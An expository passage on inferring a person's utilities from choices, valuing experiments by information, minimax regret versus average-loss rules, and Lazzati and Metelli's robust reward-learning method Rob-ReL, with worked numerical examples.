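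The person in the earlier example was indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100. An observer assumes that she maximises expected utility, and he thinks every utility for $50 between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely. He can offer her a choice between $50 and a 60 per cent chance of $100, or between $50 and a 75 per cent chance of $100. She will take the 60 per cent gamble if her utility for $50 is below 0.6, which has a probability of 0.2, and the 75 per cent gamble if it is below 0.75, which has a probability of 0.5.

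If he simply wants to reduce his uncertainty, he can set τ(W) to −log₂ μ(W), which measures information in bits. The menus are then worth

0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1,

so he should offer the 75 per cent chance. Her answer will halve the range, and six questions chosen in this way would narrow it to less than 0.01, if she made no errors.

Another observer may want to know only whether the utility of $50 is above 0.6. He gives a value of 1 to any answer that settles this and 0 to any other. The first menu always settles it, so it is worth 1. The second settles it only if she takes the $50, so it is worth 0.5.

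Structural Invariance can also lead an observer to overlook an experiment that could show his model is false. Consider a third menu, with a 50 per cent chance of $50 or a 37.5 per cent chance of $100. These are half the chances in the second menu, so an expected utility maximiser would make the corresponding choice from each. Under the theory, the two menus are therefore equally valuable, and offering the third after the second adds nothing. But someone who chooses as people often do in Allais's example might take the sure $50 from the second menu and the chance of $100 from the third. The observer will see no point in offering both menus unless he already considers such people possible. Payró and Piermont note that their general theory allows this, though Structural Invariance then takes a different form.

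### Acting before the answer is known

Sometimes an observer has to act before he can ask anything more. Manski stresses that the observer can act without accepting any of the remaining hypotheses as true.

Suppose an adviser has to choose for this person between $50 and a 75 per cent chance of $100. He has narrowed the utility of $50 to either 0.7 or 0.9, and he thinks 0.7 is nine times as likely. The gamble has a utility of 0.75 in both cases. The loss from an option is the amount by which its utility falls short of the better option's.

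| Option | Loss if $50 has utility 0.7 | Loss if $50 has utility 0.9 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Gamble | 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

He should gamble if he wants to minimise the average loss, but take the $50 if he wants to minimise the worst loss. The second rule is known as minimax regret. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov defended it in 2016 as a way to choose medical treatments. One of their reasons was that the usual alternative, a statistical test, limits how often doctors wrongly adopt a new treatment but ignores how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

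Both rules compare losses under different utility functions, and the person's choices do not determine how to compare those losses. The adviser has put both functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If he divided every number in the second function by 5, it would imply the same choices, but the gamble's worst loss would fall from 0.15 to 0.03 and he would choose the gamble under minimax regret. The scale can therefore affect what he does, even though it does not affect his predictions of her choices.

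Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the worst-case rule to reward functions. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and then act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead consider the whole feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits. They choose the action, prediction or estimate x that minimises

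max L(r, x), taken over every r in the feasible set,

where L(r, x) is the loss from x if r is the true reward function. The smallest value of this maximum shows how inadequate the data are for the task, and they call it the data's "uninformativeness".

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in expected return that any feasible reward function allows and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between them. In some other tasks, such as estimating the reward function itself, the worst-case rule may give an answer that is inconsistent with the data. If only 0.7 and 0.9 remained possible for the utility of $50, an estimate of 0.8 would have the smallest worst error, although it would certainly be wrong.

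Rob-ReL has to estimate the policies and the dynamics from samples. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, this estimation increases the worst error by no more than a chosen tolerance. The numbers of samples and computing steps grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, and halving the tolerance requires roughly four times as many samples. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies all the constraints from the data by a positive margin. The guarantee also requires the true reward function to be in the feasible set, which it may not be if the behavioural model is misspecified.

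Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated driver who values three kinds of object on a road. From one demonstration and five comparisons, Rob-ReL bounded her preference for always steering right over always steering left between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82; the true value was 0.39. An arbitrary feasible reward function could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the data did not settle which policy she preferred. Lazzati and Metelli accept that the worst-case loss may remain too large to be useful, and that the observer must then collect more data or settle for a weaker guarantee.

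Worst-case rules can also be too cautious, because they don't account for how likely each possibility is. The adviser would take the $50 even if he thought there was only one chance in a thousand that its utility was 0.9. He would almost always give up 0.05 to avoid a very rare loss of 0.15. He could exclude the unlikely utility function, but that would require a stronger assumption. With weak enough assumptions, the data have no effect on the rule's recommendation. An assistant who allowed for every possible planner would toss a coin between tea and coffee for someone who had always chosen tea.

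Averaging avoids this, but it needs a prior, and the person's past choices cannot correct a bad prior because both utility functions fit those choices equally well. In this example, the adviser's prior would have to be quite far wrong for the error to matter, since gambling has the lower average loss unless the prior gives 0.9 a probability above one in four.
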